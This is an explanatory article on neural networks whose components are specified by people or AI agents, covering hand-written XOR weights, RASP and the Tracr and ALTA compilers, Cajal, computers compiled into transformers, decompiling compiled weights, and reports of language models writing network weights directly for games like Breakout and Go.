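# Neural networks built from human-specified, human-understood components

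## What it means to specify a network's components

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function made of many small units, each of which turns several numbers into one. Adjustable numbers called weights set how strongly one unit affects the next, and so determine how the whole network behaves. In almost all networks in use, an automatic procedure finds the weights by correcting errors on examples, and nobody decides what any particular unit is for. Some researchers instead decide what each part of the network should compute, then either write its weights directly or train it until it computes that. Programs or AI agents that follow a readable design sometimes do this in the researchers' place.

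In this line of work, a component is any part of a network with its own inputs and outputs, from a single unit to a whole block of layers. A specification is a statement of what a component should compute, written in words, code or formulas.

### Neurons and layers

The smallest component is the unit, or neuron. It multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds up the products, adds one more number (the bias), and passes the total through a fixed function. With inputs x₁ to xₙ, weights w₁ to wₙ and bias b, a neuron computes

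f(w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

A larger input raises the total if its weight is positive and lowers it if its weight is negative. The bias shifts the point where the neuron begins to respond. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2024) describes the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, as the simplest choice for f and perhaps the most common. It is defined as relu(z) = max(0, z), so positive totals pass through unchanged and negative ones become zero.

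A layer is a group of neurons that work in parallel on the same inputs, and their outputs are the inputs to the next layer. Layers between the network's input and output are called hidden layers. The bend in the ReLU makes it useful to have more than one layer. Without it, each layer would be a linear function, and composing linear functions gives another linear function, so any stack of layers would be equivalent to a single layer.

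### XOR with two assigned neurons

The "exclusive or" (XOR) of two bits, x and y, is 1 when exactly one of them is 1. No linear model can compute it, because the output has to rise with y when x is 0 and fall as y rises when x is 1, but a linear model has a single fixed weight on y. *Deep Feedforward Networks* (Goodfellow, Bengio and Courville, 2016) shows that the linear model with the lowest squared error outputs 0.5 for every input.

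Two hidden neurons are enough to solve the problem. Goodfellow and his co-authors write the weights down without any training, and the resulting network is

XOR(x, y) = relu(x + y) − 2·relu(x + y − 1)

Both hidden neurons give each input a weight of 1. They differ only in their biases, 0 and −1. The output neuron, which has no ReLU here, gives them weights of 1 and −2. All four cases come out right:

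| x | y | relu(x + y) | relu(x + y − 1) | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 − 2 = 0 |

The first neuron counts how many of the inputs are 1. The second is an AND gate, which outputs 1 only when both inputs are 1. The output neuron takes the count and subtracts two whenever the AND gate is on. It does this because the count is already the right answer except when both inputs are 1, where it is too high by two. Each number in the network therefore has a reason that readers can check.

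A specification like this one also lets us predict what the network loses under ablation, which means removing a component or fixing its output at a constant. Setting the AND neuron to zero changes the outputs to 0, 1, 1 and 2. The network still counts the 1s in its input, and it fails only when both bits are 1, as the description implies. An ablation result is hard to interpret without knowing which kind of ablation produced it, because the choice of constant matters. Fixing the same neuron at 1/4, its average over the four inputs, changes the outputs to −0.5, 0.5, 0.5 and 1.5, which are all wrong by at least a half.

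### XOR by training

Nobody builds large networks the way the table above was built — Jurafsky and Martin, who work through nearly the same example, remark that they "just stipulated" its weights. The ordinary method is gradient descent. It starts from small random weights and a loss function, a single number that measures how far the network's outputs are from the right answers. The gradient is the list of slopes of that loss, one for each weight and bias, and each slope gives the rate at which the loss would change if that one number rose a little. Gradient descent then moves every weight and bias a small step in the direction that lowers the loss:

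new w = w − η · (slope of the loss with respect to w)

Here η is the step size, or learning rate. The procedure repeats this many times, changing only the weights and biases. The number of layers, the number of neurons and the choice of f stay as the designers set them.

The training examples give correct answers only for the output layer, which is why, as Goodfellow and colleagues explain, the other layers are called "hidden". Gradient descent could arrive at the tidy XOR solution, since no other setting has a lower loss, but they add that in practice it usually reaches a less clean one. The trained network gives the right outputs, but no one has specified what its hidden neurons do, so anyone who wants to know has to work it out after training.

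In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network to compute XOR. With two hidden layers of three neurons each and one output neuron, it was small enough for them to try every explanation of a given type. They began with circuits, which are sets of components, with the weights joining them, that together perform one identifiable computation. For each possible circuit, they removed every neuron and connection outside it and ran what was left on XOR inputs. Eighty-five circuits still gave perfect answers. For each of these, they looked for ways to label the neurons as logic gates so that every label agreed with the labels feeding into it. They found an average of 535.8 ways per circuit, or about 45,500 in total.

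They also searched in the opposite direction, starting from two candidate formulas for XOR and looking for neurons that could represent the formulas' intermediate values. They tested the matches with interchange interventions, which replace a component's value on one input with its value on another and check whether the output changes as the formula predicts. Both formulas passed perfectly, with their intermediate values assigned to neurons in 159 different ways.

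These counts depend on the task and the size of the network. XOR has only four distinct inputs, so many explanations can easily fit it. When Méloux and colleagues trained networks on several logic gates at once, the number of explanations fell, though the change was no longer significant beyond four gates. Widening the hidden layers from two neurons to five raised the median number of circuit readings per network from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one. They do not claim to have shown the same for large language models, where nobody could carry out such a search, but a network of seven neurons ought to be easier to explain.

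The hand-written XOR network has the same problem. Its first neuron is above zero whenever at least one input is 1, so a reader could call it an OR gate and describe the whole network as "OR, unless AND", which fits as well as the counting explanation. The difference is that here someone chose the counting explanation first and derived the weights from it, though whether deriving them this way amounts to understanding is a separate question.

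### The components of a transformer

Much of the work on specified components concerns the transformer, the design behind current language models. A transformer handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It first turns each token into a list of numbers, called its embedding, and every token position then carries a list of that length through the network. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) call this the residual stream and stress that, at any depth, it is simply the embedding plus everything earlier layers have added. The stream itself does no computing; layers read from it and add their results back in.

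Two kinds of layer alternate. An attention layer contains several attention heads, which move information between tokens. At each position, a head compares a "query" made from the current token with a "key" made from each token so far, and uses the results to compute proportions over those tokens. It then blends "value" vectors from the tokens in those proportions and adds a transformed version of the blend to the stream. Elhage and colleagues point out that separate weights determine where a head takes information from and what information it takes. A specification of a head therefore has two parts, such as "go to the previous token" and "copy which word it is".

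The other kind is the MLP layer (short for "multilayer perceptron", an old name for networks like the XOR example). It consists of ordinary neurons and processes each position separately. A final set of weights turns the stream into a score for every possible next token.

The XOR network fits into this scheme with the addition of an attention head. If the two bits sit on neighbouring tokens, an MLP layer at the second token has no access to the first bit, so the head must first copy that bit into an unused part of the second token's stream. Two MLP neurons with the weights given above can then read both bits and write the answer to a third place. Most of the designer's extra work is keeping track of which part of the stream holds what, so that every component reads from and writes to the right places.

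A trained transformer has no such agreement to consult. Elhage and colleagues note that one could rotate the whole residual stream, along with all the weights that interact with it, without changing the model's behaviour, so there is no reason to expect the stream's individual numbers to mean anything on their own. The stream is also crowded, since a single MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. Their analysis dealt mainly with small models without MLP layers, partly because they had had "much less success" in understanding MLP layers.

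### Three degrees of specification

Designers can specify a component's job more or less tightly. The tightest way is for a person, a program or an AI agent to set every weight according to the design, without any training. The XOR formula is a small example. Tracr produces larger ones by compiling programs in a small language named RASP into transformer weights. Any mistake in such a network comes from the design or from its translation into weights.

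A looser way to specify a component is to state what it should compute and then train it to do so. For XOR, one could add two penalties to the loss, one that grows as the first hidden neuron departs from the count and one that grows as the second departs from AND. Gradient descent would still choose the weights, and the match would be approximate. Concept-based models are also specified this way. They route every prediction through a layer of interpretable concepts, so a bird classifier might have to predict wing colour and beak shape before predicting the species. For networks of this kind, one needs to measure faithfulness, the degree to which a component does what its specification or description says.

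In the loosest form of specification, designers may constrain only the form of the parts. For example, they could require each hidden neuron in the XOR network to be a logic gate but let training determine which one. Training might produce OR and AND, or it might produce "x and not y" and "y and not x", since either pair is enough to build XOR. Either network would be readable, but nobody would have chosen its gates. *Learning Transformer Programs* takes this approach, training transformers under constraints that allow them to be converted into readable code. *Interpretable weight-space programming builds transparent transformers and brain encoding models* (Mehta, Singh and colleagues, 2026) mentions all three of these examples as forerunners of its own method, in which an AI agent writes the weights.

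### Nets built to order

Hand-set networks are older than trained ones. McCulloch and Pitts (1943), in *A Logical Calculus of the Ideas Immanent in Nervous Activity*, described a neuron that either fires or stays silent at each time step. It fires if enough of its excitatory connections were active one step earlier and no inhibitory connection was. The wiring never changes. McCulloch and Pitts proved that a logical expression over past firings can describe the behaviour of any such net without loops, and that one can build a net to match a given expression of this sort. Nearly the only restriction is that the expression must be false when all its inputs are silent. The proof shows how to build the net, and they recommended this method as a practical way of "constructing nervous nets to order".

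McCulloch and Pitts's worked example is an illusion in which a cold object feels hot if it touches the skin for a moment, but feels only cold if the contact lasts longer. They write the two requirements as logic and build the network from the innermost bracket outwards. One helper neuron repeats the cold receptor's signal a step late. A second fires when that delayed signal is on and the receptor itself has gone quiet, which means that the cold was brief. The "heat" neuron fires after either the heat receptor or this second helper, and the "cold" neuron fires when the cold receptor has been active for two steps running. All four neurons have a stated job. McCulloch and Pitts also note in passing that an indefinite number of differently wired nets realise any such expression. Méloux and colleagues met the same difficulty some eighty years later, working from networks back to explanations.

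Setting connections by hand did not scale. A modern network may have billions of weights, and Goodfellow and colleagues observe that one cannot simply guess a solution of that size. They also note that designing features by hand for tasks such as speech recognition took decades of effort for each task, and that the features carried over poorly to other tasks. Training removed the need for this labour, but it also meant that engineers no longer stated what each component was for.

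The idea came back because trained components turned out to be hard to interpret. For *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) spent thousands of hours studying the neurons of InceptionV1, an image-recognition network, and found many that they could explain. They also found neurons with several meanings, such as one that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. If a neuron with five unrelated meanings feeds into another with five, the single weight between them represents 25 connections that nobody can consider separately.

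An interpretation of a component might also be wrong. After working out how certain neurons detect curves, Olah and colleagues checked their description in several ways, one of which was to use it to set all the weights of a curve detector by hand. The copy behaved much like the original. This is stronger evidence than a plausible label, because a bad description would have produced a bad detector, though a close copy could still differ from the original on rare images. Later proposals to rebuild a trained model from described parts extend this check to whole networks.

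AI agents used by Mehta and colleagues wrote the weights of small transformers without any training, and these transformers scored 100% on unseen examples of 13 algorithmic tasks such as multiplication and sorting. *Reading Made-Up Minds* is therefore now too strong as a general claim when it grants to critics of neural networks that "no one can write the weights by hand" and holds that nothing suggests anyone ever will. The essay may well be right about large networks. The same agents did noticeably worse on four language tasks, for which there is no known algorithm to write down. On one of these, recognising paraphrases, they scored lower than they would have by always giving the most common answer.

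## Compiling a program into transformer weights

Anyone who writes a transformer's weights by hand has to keep track of which part of the residual stream holds which value. A compiler can do this instead. Just as an ordinary compiler translates readable code into machine instructions, a compiler for transformers translates readable code into weights. A person writes a few lines describing the computation, and the compiler sets all the weights.

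The program must be written in a language whose operations a transformer can carry out. An ordinary program can repeat a step as many times as its data require, but a standard transformer passes every input through the same fixed stack of layers. *Thinking Like Transformers* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2021) introduced a language designed around such restrictions, called RASP (Restricted Access Sequence Processing Language).

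### RASP

Every variable in RASP is a sequence as long as the input. The two built-in sequences are `tokens`, which is the input itself, and `indices`, which numbers the positions from 0. On the input "hello", `tokens` is h, e, l, l, o and `indices` is 0, 1, 2, 3, 4. Programmers build new sequences from these.

Elementwise operations work on each position separately. Adding 1 to `indices` gives 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, and testing whether `tokens` equals "l" gives true at the two l's and false elsewhere. These operations correspond to MLP layers, which also process one position at a time.

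Two operations work together to move information between positions. `select` compares a sequence of keys with a sequence of queries under a condition such as "equal" or "less than", and produces a grid of true and false entries marking which positions are selected for each position. `aggregate` then averages another sequence over the selected positions. For example, if the first two entries of 10, 20, 30 are selected for a position, it receives 15. Together, the operations describe an attention head, and they correspond to the two halves that Elhage and colleagues separated. `select` determines where the head takes information from, and `aggregate` determines what it takes.

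| RASP | Part of the transformer |
|---|---|
| `tokens`, `indices` | Embeddings of the tokens and their positions |
| Elementwise operations | MLP layers |
| `select` | An attention head's comparison of queries with keys |
| `aggregate` | The head's blend of values, added to the stream |

Two lines of RASP reverse a word:

```
flip = select(indices, length - indices - 1, ==)
reverse = aggregate(flip, tokens)
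```

The program reverses "hey" to "yeh": position 0 copies the token at position 2, position 1 copies its own token, and position 2 copies the token at position 0. This requires `length`, which the program also has to compute. One head attends evenly to every position and averages a sequence that is 1 at the first position and 0 elsewhere. With n tokens the average is 1/n, and an elementwise step turns this into n.

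A RASP program implies a size for the transformer. Each `aggregate` needs an attention head, which must come after everything it depends on. Reversal needs one head to find the length and a later one to reverse the sequence, so two layers with one head each are enough. Weiss and colleagues checked such predictions by training ordinary transformers. The best of four transformers with the predicted size reversed sequences with 99.99% accuracy, while transformers with only one layer averaged 23.1%. For sorting, the RASP program needs two layers, but trained transformers with one layer still averaged 99.0%, apparently because the alphabet was small enough for them to count each symbol and work out the order from the counts. A program therefore gives only an upper bound on the size that a task requires.

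Weiss and colleagues covered the layout of heads and layers but left the weights, in particular those of the MLPs, outside the scope of their work.

### How Tracr produces the weights

Lindner, Kramár and colleagues (2023), in *Tracr*, supplied the missing step with a compiler that turns RASP programs into the weights of a decoder-only transformer, the type most language models use. The one change they made to the standard design was to leave out layer normalisation, a rescaling step. Their main example is a program that computes, at each position, what fraction of the tokens so far are "x":

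```
is_x = (tokens == "x")
prevs = select(indices, indices, <=)
frac_prevs = aggregate(prevs, is_x)
```

Tracr first traces the program into a graph that shows which variables depend on which. Here `is_x` depends on `tokens`, `prevs` depends on `indices`, and `frac_prevs` depends on both `is_x` and `prevs`.

The compiler then works out every value each variable could take, which is possible because the vocabulary and the maximum input length are finite. How it stores the variables depends on these values. A categorical variable gets one dimension of the residual stream for each possible value, with a 1 in the dimension for its current value and 0 in the others (a "one-hot" encoding). A numerical variable gets a single dimension that holds the number itself.

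Next, Tracr translates each operation separately, using a library of hand-designed blocks. Elementwise operations become MLP blocks, which act as lookup tables when the inputs and outputs are categorical and as piecewise approximations of the function when they are numerical. Each `select` and `aggregate` pair becomes an attention head.

The compiler then assigns the blocks to layers. It uses the length of the longest chain of dependencies leading to each block to decide how late the block must come, and puts blocks that can run in parallel in the same layer. This method always respects the dependencies but sometimes uses more layers than necessary. Tracr also reserves directions in the residual stream for each variable throughout the network, at right angles to those of all other variables, so that no variable can overwrite another. Finally, it writes out the weight matrices.

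For the example program, the stream has 14 dimensions. Twelve hold the input: the tokens, the positions, a constant 1 and a marker for the beginning of the sequence. The other two hold `is_x` and `frac_prevs`. The network has two attention layers and two MLP layers, but only the first MLP layer and the second attention layer do anything. The remaining layers are there because the architecture always starts with attention and puts an MLP layer after every attention layer.

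On the input x a c x, the first MLP writes a 1 into the `is_x` dimension wherever the token is "x". The head in the second attention layer attends equally to the current token and all earlier ones, averages their `is_x` values and writes the result into the `frac_prevs` dimension:

| Token | `is_x`, from the first MLP | Tokens the head attends to | `frac_prevs`, from the head |
|---|---|---|---|
| x | 1 | x | 1 |
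| a | 0 | x, a | 1/2 |
| c | 0 | x, a, c | 1/3 |
| x | 1 | x, a, c, x | 2/4 = 1/2 |

An attention head never makes a strict true-or-false choice, because it turns its scores into proportions with an exponential function (the softmax). Tracr gets close to one by making the scores extreme. It gives a selected token a score of 1, an unselected token 0 and the beginning marker 1/2, then multiplies these scores by 100. At the token "c", the exponentials are e¹⁰⁰ for each of x, a and c, e⁵⁰ for the marker and e⁰ for the final x. Each of the three selected tokens therefore gets about a third of the attention, and the marker gets less than one part in 10²². When a position selects no tokens, the marker receives almost all the attention, which has to go somewhere because the proportions must add up to 1.

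Tracr uses the same marker to count how many positions a selector picks. It builds a head that attends to those positions and the marker, with a value of 1 at the marker and 0 elsewhere. If the selector picks w positions, the head outputs 1/(1 + w), and the next MLP recovers w. The compiled program for sorting distinct numbers uses this count to find each number's rank, and a second head then moves each number to its place.

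As with the XOR network, the effect of an ablation is easy to predict. Removing the first MLP from the "x"-counting network would leave `is_x` at 0 and make the network output 0 at every token.

### Compressing a compiled network

Reserving separate directions for every variable is wasteful. Trained networks seem instead to store many features in fewer dimensions by letting the directions overlap, which is called superposition. Lindner and colleagues used Tracr to study this under controlled conditions. They froze all the compiled weights and trained only one new matrix, shared by every layer, to translate between the original stream and a narrower one. The loss measured both whether the compressed network gave the right output and how closely it matched the original network's output at every layer.

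For the "x"-counting program, six dimensions did essentially as well as the original 14. With eight dimensions, the trained matrix gave mostly separate directions to the variables that the task needs and discarded the unneeded tokens a, b and c. The directions for the position variables overlapped. The variable `is_x` and the input dimension for the token "x", which hold nearly the same information, also partly overlapped.

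This kind of training can move a network away from its design, as it did with the sorting program. After compression, the network was almost perfectly accurate, but the average cosine similarity between its layer outputs and the original's was only about 0.8, where 1 would mean that they pointed in the same direction. Lindner and colleagues traced the gap to the variable that holds each number's target position. Tracr had stored it as a one-hot vector, but the compressed network seemed to store it as a single number, so the compiler's labels no longer described the network exactly. This happened even though the training could change only one matrix and the loss directly penalised such departures. The researchers found the change only by comparing intermediate values, since the network's answers were still almost always correct.

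### Known answers for testing other methods

Compiled networks are useful partly because their workings are already known. Researchers usually cannot check an explanation of a trained network against the truth, but they can test their method on a compiled network by seeing whether it recovers the program. Lindner and colleagues report that Conmy and colleagues used Tracr this way in 2023 to evaluate a method for finding circuits automatically. Collections of test networks followed. *Spec2Weights* (2026) describes how Tracr-Bench uses a language model to write RASP programs, which Tracr then compiles. InterpBench trains networks to follow a known structure and aims at more realistic cases.

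A good score on compiled networks is weak evidence that a method will work on trained ones. Tracr's variables line up with individual dimensions of the residual stream, so one can read them off by inspection. Lindner and colleagues warn that a method might exploit this, and they regard such tests as "a minimum bar rather than a full validation". A method could also fail on compiled networks but work on trained ones, if it depends on some feature that compiled networks lack.

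### Limits of RASP and Tracr

Tracr does not support all of RASP. It cannot directly compile a selector that joins two conditions with "or". Adding the scores of the two conditions gives 2 where both hold and 1 where only one does. After multiplication by 100, the head puts practically all of its attention on the tokens that satisfy both, which amounts to "and". A programmer can avoid this by first creating a variable for every combination of values, but the number of dimensions then grows as the product of the number of values each variable can take. Lindner and colleagues still compiled programs for all the tasks in the original RASP work, though some needed changes.

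Other limits come from RASP itself. A language model outputs a probability for every possible next token, and its components often make some tokens only a little more or less likely. RASP cannot express this, and its selectors are all-or-nothing. The most fundamental limit is that somebody has to know the algorithm. Weiss and colleagues do not expect anyone to write a strong language model in RASP, because no one can write one in any programming language. Lindner and colleagues likewise think Tracr will probably never compile a full one.

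Several later languages change what a programmer can write. *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?* (2023) defines RASP-L, a restricted version of RASP for transformers that produce text one token at a time and cannot look ahead. *Mechanisms of Symbol Processing for In-Context Learning in Transformer Networks* (2024) compiles PSL, a language inspired by production systems, a kind of model from cognitive science. ALTA is the most developed successor.

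### Loops and smaller tables in ALTA

*ALTA* (Shaw, Cohan and colleagues, 2024) addresses two weaknesses of Tracr, its lack of loops and the size of its lookup tables. It supports loops by compiling programs to transformers whose layers all share the same weights, so each additional layer repeats the same step. The network can stop when a chosen variable indicates that the computation is finished.

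For example, their parity program finds whether a sequence of bits contains an odd number of 1s. Each position has a parity bit, which starts as its input bit, and a "done" bit, which starts at 1 only for the first position. Attention heads copy both bits from the neighbour on the left. If the neighbour is done and the current position is not, the MLP replaces the current parity bit with the XOR of the two positions' parity bits and marks the current position as done. The input 1, 0, 1 becomes 1, 1, 1 after one layer and 1, 1, 0 after two. The final 0 is correct because the input has two 1s. A sequence of N bits takes N − 1 layers.

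To keep the MLPs small, ALTA replaces full lookup tables with rules that include only the relevant variables. Shaw and colleagues give the example of checking whether a string of N characters, each with K possible values, is one of V known words. A simple lookup table needs Kᴺ hidden dimensions, while a set of rules needs V. For five-letter strings, a 26-letter alphabet and a vocabulary of 1,000 words, the table needs about 11.9 million dimensions and the rules need 1,000. Their largest demonstration solves SCAN, a set of tasks that turn commands such as "jump twice" into sequences of actions. The program's variables have more than 10⁶⁰ possible combinations of values, yet the MLPs need fewer than 2,000 hidden dimensions. The compiled network was right on every example in the dataset, but it needed up to 512 layers for the longest ones because the program works in many small steps.

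A compiled network proves that a transformer can represent an algorithm, but does not show whether training would find it. Shaw and colleagues trained transformers to compute parity (whether the number of 1s is odd or even) on sequences of up to 20 bits and tested them on sequences of 21 to 40 bits. The networks failed whenever a sequence contained more 1s than any in the training data. One would expect this if the networks count all the 1s at once and then look up the parity of the total, since the training data contain no examples of larger totals to learn from.

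They also trained the MLP on the intermediate values of a written program and compiled the rest of the weights. With a version of the step-by-step program that refers to neighbours by relative position, the network generalised to all the tested lengths. With the count-and-look-up program, it failed on larger totals, as the ordinary trained networks had. The step-by-step program reduces to seven rules and the count-and-look-up program to 31, so ordinary training did not favour the program with fewer rules, though it may have favoured the one that needs fewer layers.

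ALTA retains some of the older limits. It has little support for arithmetic on real numbers and none for probabilistic outputs.

### Joining compiled parts to trained ones

For tasks such as recognising handwriting, people can state only part of the algorithm. *Compiling to linear neurons* (Velez-Ginorio, Amin and colleagues, 2025) introduces Cajal, a language for such tasks. A programmer writes the known part in Cajal, connects it to ordinary untrained layers and trains the whole network.

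Gradient descent needs smooth functions, and an if-statement jumps from one branch to the other. Cajal avoids the jump by compiling to linear neurons, which have no ReLU and compute only weighted sums. The language is "linear" in a matching sense: with a few exceptions, a program must use each variable exactly once. True becomes the vector (1, 0) and false becomes (0, 1). Single numbers would not work. If true were 2 and false were 5, a function that always returns true would have to send both 2 and 5 to 2, and multiplication by one weight cannot do that. With the vectors, an if-statement whose condition is (a, b) outputs

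a · (result of the "then" branch) + b · (result of the "else" branch)

A definite condition picks one branch, and an uncertain one blends the two, so small changes in the condition cause small changes in the output. Velez-Ginorio and colleagues prove that a compiled program that returns true or false gives the same answer as its source code. The proof also covers programs with inputs, if the compiler produced those inputs. It doesn't cover a condition such as (1.3, 4.7), which a trained layer might well produce, so they tested that case experimentally.

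The main test used images of handwritten digits. The network had to return an image unchanged if it showed a 1 and turn it into a 1 otherwise. The test compared an ordinary three-layer network with one that had a compiled if-statement joining three parts: a trained part to decide whether the digit was a 1, a fixed part to copy the image, and a trained part to draw a 1. Both had 627,200 trainable weights. The best networks with the if-statement consistently did better than the best ordinary ones across 16 combinations of learning rate and batch size, each with five random starts. The ordinary network typically learned to output the same picture of a 1 for every input.

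This comparison favours the designed network, because its fixed part already handled the hardest step of the task, returning the original image. The researchers also acknowledge that some ordinary network could probably solve the task. Their second task, deciding whether two digits are both even or both odd, allows a closer comparison, because one of the networks had the same layout but a random, trainable map in place of the compiled logic. They report that learning benefited more when the compiler satisfied a stronger guarantee.

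The design also helped the researchers find a mistake. The network failed to return one image of a 1 that looked rather like a 2. They examined the part that made the decision and found that it was treating the digit as something other than a 1. When they changed that part's output by hand, the network returned the image correctly. They then fixed the error by adding a training penalty for wrong decisions at that point. They could do this because they knew where in the network the decision was supposed to be. *Compiling to recurrent neurons* (2025) adds repetition to Cajal and compiles it to neurons whose output feeds back into them.

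### From logic gates to networks

Compilers also raise the theoretical question of which computations a network of specified parts can perform and how large it has to be. Kratsios, Zvigelsky and Hart (2025) answer it for ReLU networks in *Quantifying The Limits of AI Reasoning*. They start from a circuit, meaning a diagram of elementary operations such as AND, addition or taking a maximum, and replace each operation with a small ReLU network that computes it. The AND neuron in the hand-written XOR network is a small example of such a replacement. The resulting network has roughly the shape of the original diagram, and its number of neurons grows with the number of operations.

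On a digital computer the copy is exact, including how sums wrap around when they exceed the largest number the machine can store. This works because a computer can store only finitely many different numbers and the construction gives the weights slightly more precision than the data. Kratsios and colleagues derive networks of cubic size for shortest-path problems on graphs, and of roughly quadratic size for simulating a Turing machine (the standard abstract model of a computer) that eventually stops.

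They conclude that no reasoning task is beyond the reach of neural networks. This is right in one sense, but the construction requires an existing circuit, so it doesn't help with tasks for which nobody has an algorithm. The number of neurons also grows with the running time, so a long computation requires a very large network.

### Computers inside transformers

Tracr has to compile a new network for each program. Another approach is to compile a general-purpose computer once and supply programs as input. *Looped Transformers as Programmable Computers* (Giannou, Rajput and colleagues, 2023) describes such a design. The input sequence holds both the instructions and the memory, and a transformer with hand-chosen weights runs in a loop, carrying out instructions on each pass. Shaw and colleagues wrote an ALTA program that does something similar for SUBLEQ, a one-instruction language that can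 express any computation if memory is unlimited.

Work from 2026 makes much larger claims for practical use. *Can LLMs Be Computers?* (Tzamos, 2026), the company Percepta's account of its own work, reports building a computer inside a transformer that can run arbitrary C code for millions of steps in seconds. A transformer normally compares each new token with all the earlier ones, so every step takes longer than the last. According to an informal blog post by @austegard.com, *Yes, LLMs Can Be Computers. Now What?*, Percepta addresses this by giving attention heads only two dimensions and placing memory addresses on a parabola.

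A little algebra shows why a parabola helps. Suppose that address k has the key (2k, −k²) and that a request for address q has the query (q, 1). The score is then

2qk − k² = q² − (q − k)²

which is highest when k equals q, so the head retrieves exactly the requested address. Because the keys are points in a plane, a geometric search can find the best match without checking them all, in time that grows only with the logarithm of their number.

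Others have put computing machinery into existing language models. *A CPU Inside an LLM* (2026) compiles exact circuits into a pretrained model's weights without gradient descent. *LM2 Compiling a Language Model into Another Model Weights* (2026) builds on QwenPU and Qwenputer, in which Divyansh Agrawal compiled a vector processor and a computer into language models' weights.

The specified components of a Tracr network do parts of the task, such as marking each "x", while those of a compiled computer fetch instructions and look up memory. Understanding how a compiled computer does a task requires reading the program in its input. Compiling a trained language model, as *LM2* does, doesn't explain that model any further, because a compiler can carry over only the structure that its source already has.

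### Recovering the program from the weights

Thurnherr and Riesen (2024), in *Neural Decompiling of Tracr Transformers*, trained a transformer named TraDe to turn compiled weights back into programs. TraDe receives the weights of a compiled network, one matrix at a time, and outputs a program. To build a dataset, they generated about 533,000 random RASP programs of 5 to 12 lines and compiled each one with Tracr.

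TraDe exactly reproduced 26% of 1,000 new programs. 91% of its outputs compiled, and 73% computed the same function as the original. These figures come from the realistic setting, in which TraDe continues from its own earlier output. When it was instead given the correct program up to each point and had to supply only the next piece, exact matches rose to 30%, but only 60% of the outputs compiled and 41% were equivalent to the original. Thurnherr and Riesen suggest that working from its own earlier output lets the model stay consistent with it.

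The 73% is probably easier to reach than it sounds. In a sample of 10,000 of the random programs, about 60% gave the same outputs as some other program on all 1,000 test inputs, though only about 5% had identical code. Random programs evidently tend to compute the same functions, so a decompiler can often match a network's behaviour without recovering its steps.

Trained networks would be much harder to decompile, because gradient descent produces dense weights with no visible order, whereas Tracr's weights are mostly zeros in regular patterns. TraDe also has about a thousand times as many parameters as the networks it decompiles, which would rule out its use on large models. Thurnherr and Riesen note that even when it succeeds, a person may need several minutes to work out what a short RASP program does. They propose training on compressed Tracr networks next, since those contain some trained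 weights. *Weights to Code* (2026) instead trains an architecture that stays close to RASP's operations throughout training, then extracts short algebraic programs from the trained weights.

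## Language models that write weights directly

Tracr and ALTA both start from a program written in a special language. In November 2026, Takehi, Teoh and colleagues at MIT reported in *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming* that a general-purpose language model could produce the weights itself from an ordinary description of a task. They call this weight-space programming, a term that also covers reading a network's weights to work out what it does and editing them to change its behaviour.

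### A Breakout player in one reply

Their best-known example of writing from scratch is a network that plays Breakout, a game in which the player slides a paddle to bounce a ball at a wall of bricks. They used the version from MinAtar, a set of miniature Atari games on a 10×10 grid. OpenAI's language model GPT-6 Astra received a description of the game and its source code. It had to supply in a single reply the 20,486 weights of a network with two hidden layers of 32 neurons each. Every weight started at zero, and Astra had no way to run code, train the network or watch it play.

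The network averaged 517.4 points over 1,000 games. For comparison, the MIT group trained a network of the same shape for 500 million steps with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning method that adjusts the weights to raise the network's score. That network averaged 25.3. In *Weight-Space Programming*, Maier (2026) sorts the group's eight experiments by strength of evidence and counts these scores among the well-measured results. He notes that the group released every prompt and reply, and that an audit of all 1,125 model turns found no use of tools beyond those each experiment allowed.

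Astra's networks scored lower than PPO's on two other MinAtar games, with 53.2 against 55.2 on Asterix and 53.1 against 88.9 on Seaquest. The headline claim that written networks outplay trained ones is based on a comparison with PPO networks trained for only 100 million steps.

For Go on a 9×9 board, Astra wrote a network of 1.5 million weights. It could use Python this time, and in some versions of the test it could also run the network up to 50 times to check its work. The design tracks standard features of the game, such as which groups of stones are about to be captured. With 50 runs allowed, Astra produced networks that won 70 to 79% of games against a PPO network of the same size. When it couldn't run the network at all, the win rate was 26 to 43%.

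Astra also repaired existing models. Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small language model, often repeats itself until it runs out of room to answer. Astra traced the loops to one direction in the output of two MLP layers and subtracted it, which raised the model's score on the MATH-500 test from 7.9% to 48.1%. The edit reduced the looping without adding mathematical skill. The same approach barely helped Gemma 3 270M, which rarely loops. Barry (2026), in *Can a Linear Program Do Weight-Space Programming?*, found that conventional optimisation makes the same repair by changing an eighth as many weights.

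### Checking the result on mirrored games

Goworek, Hickey and colleagues (2026) began testing these claims at the Alan Turing Institute the day after the claims appeared, and report the results in *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming*. In three new runs, Astra wrote Breakout networks that scored 514, 550 and 307. Its Asterix networks averaged 66, a little above the MIT figure for that game, and its Seaquest networks reached 26, about half the MIT figure.

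To test whether Astra was just reproducing a Breakout network from its training data, the researchers invented two variants of the game, a left-right mirror image and an upside-down version. Astra's network for the ordinary game scored 0.5 and 0.0 on them. The networks it wrote for the variants averaged 515 on both, so it was evidently working from the code in its prompt.

Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 can also do this, but less reliably. Two of its three networks for the mirror-image game scored about 450. In five of nine runs, however, it used its whole output budget on reasoning and wrote no weights.

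### The program inside the network

Only 815 of the weights in Astra's original Breakout network are non-zero, and only six of the 32 first-layer neurons do anything. In the Breakout network that Goworek and colleagues analysed, two neurons track which way the ball is moving and four predict the column where it will land, allowing for bounces off the walls. The second layer moves the paddle towards that column. No part of the network responds to the bricks, presumably because a player who always returns the ball will hit them anyway.

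The weights leading into the second layer run into the hundreds, so a small difference in the input switches a neuron fully on or off. By contrast, a network trained with PPO for the same game uses nearly all its weights, and their median size is 0.08, compared with 10 for the non-zero weights in Astra's network.

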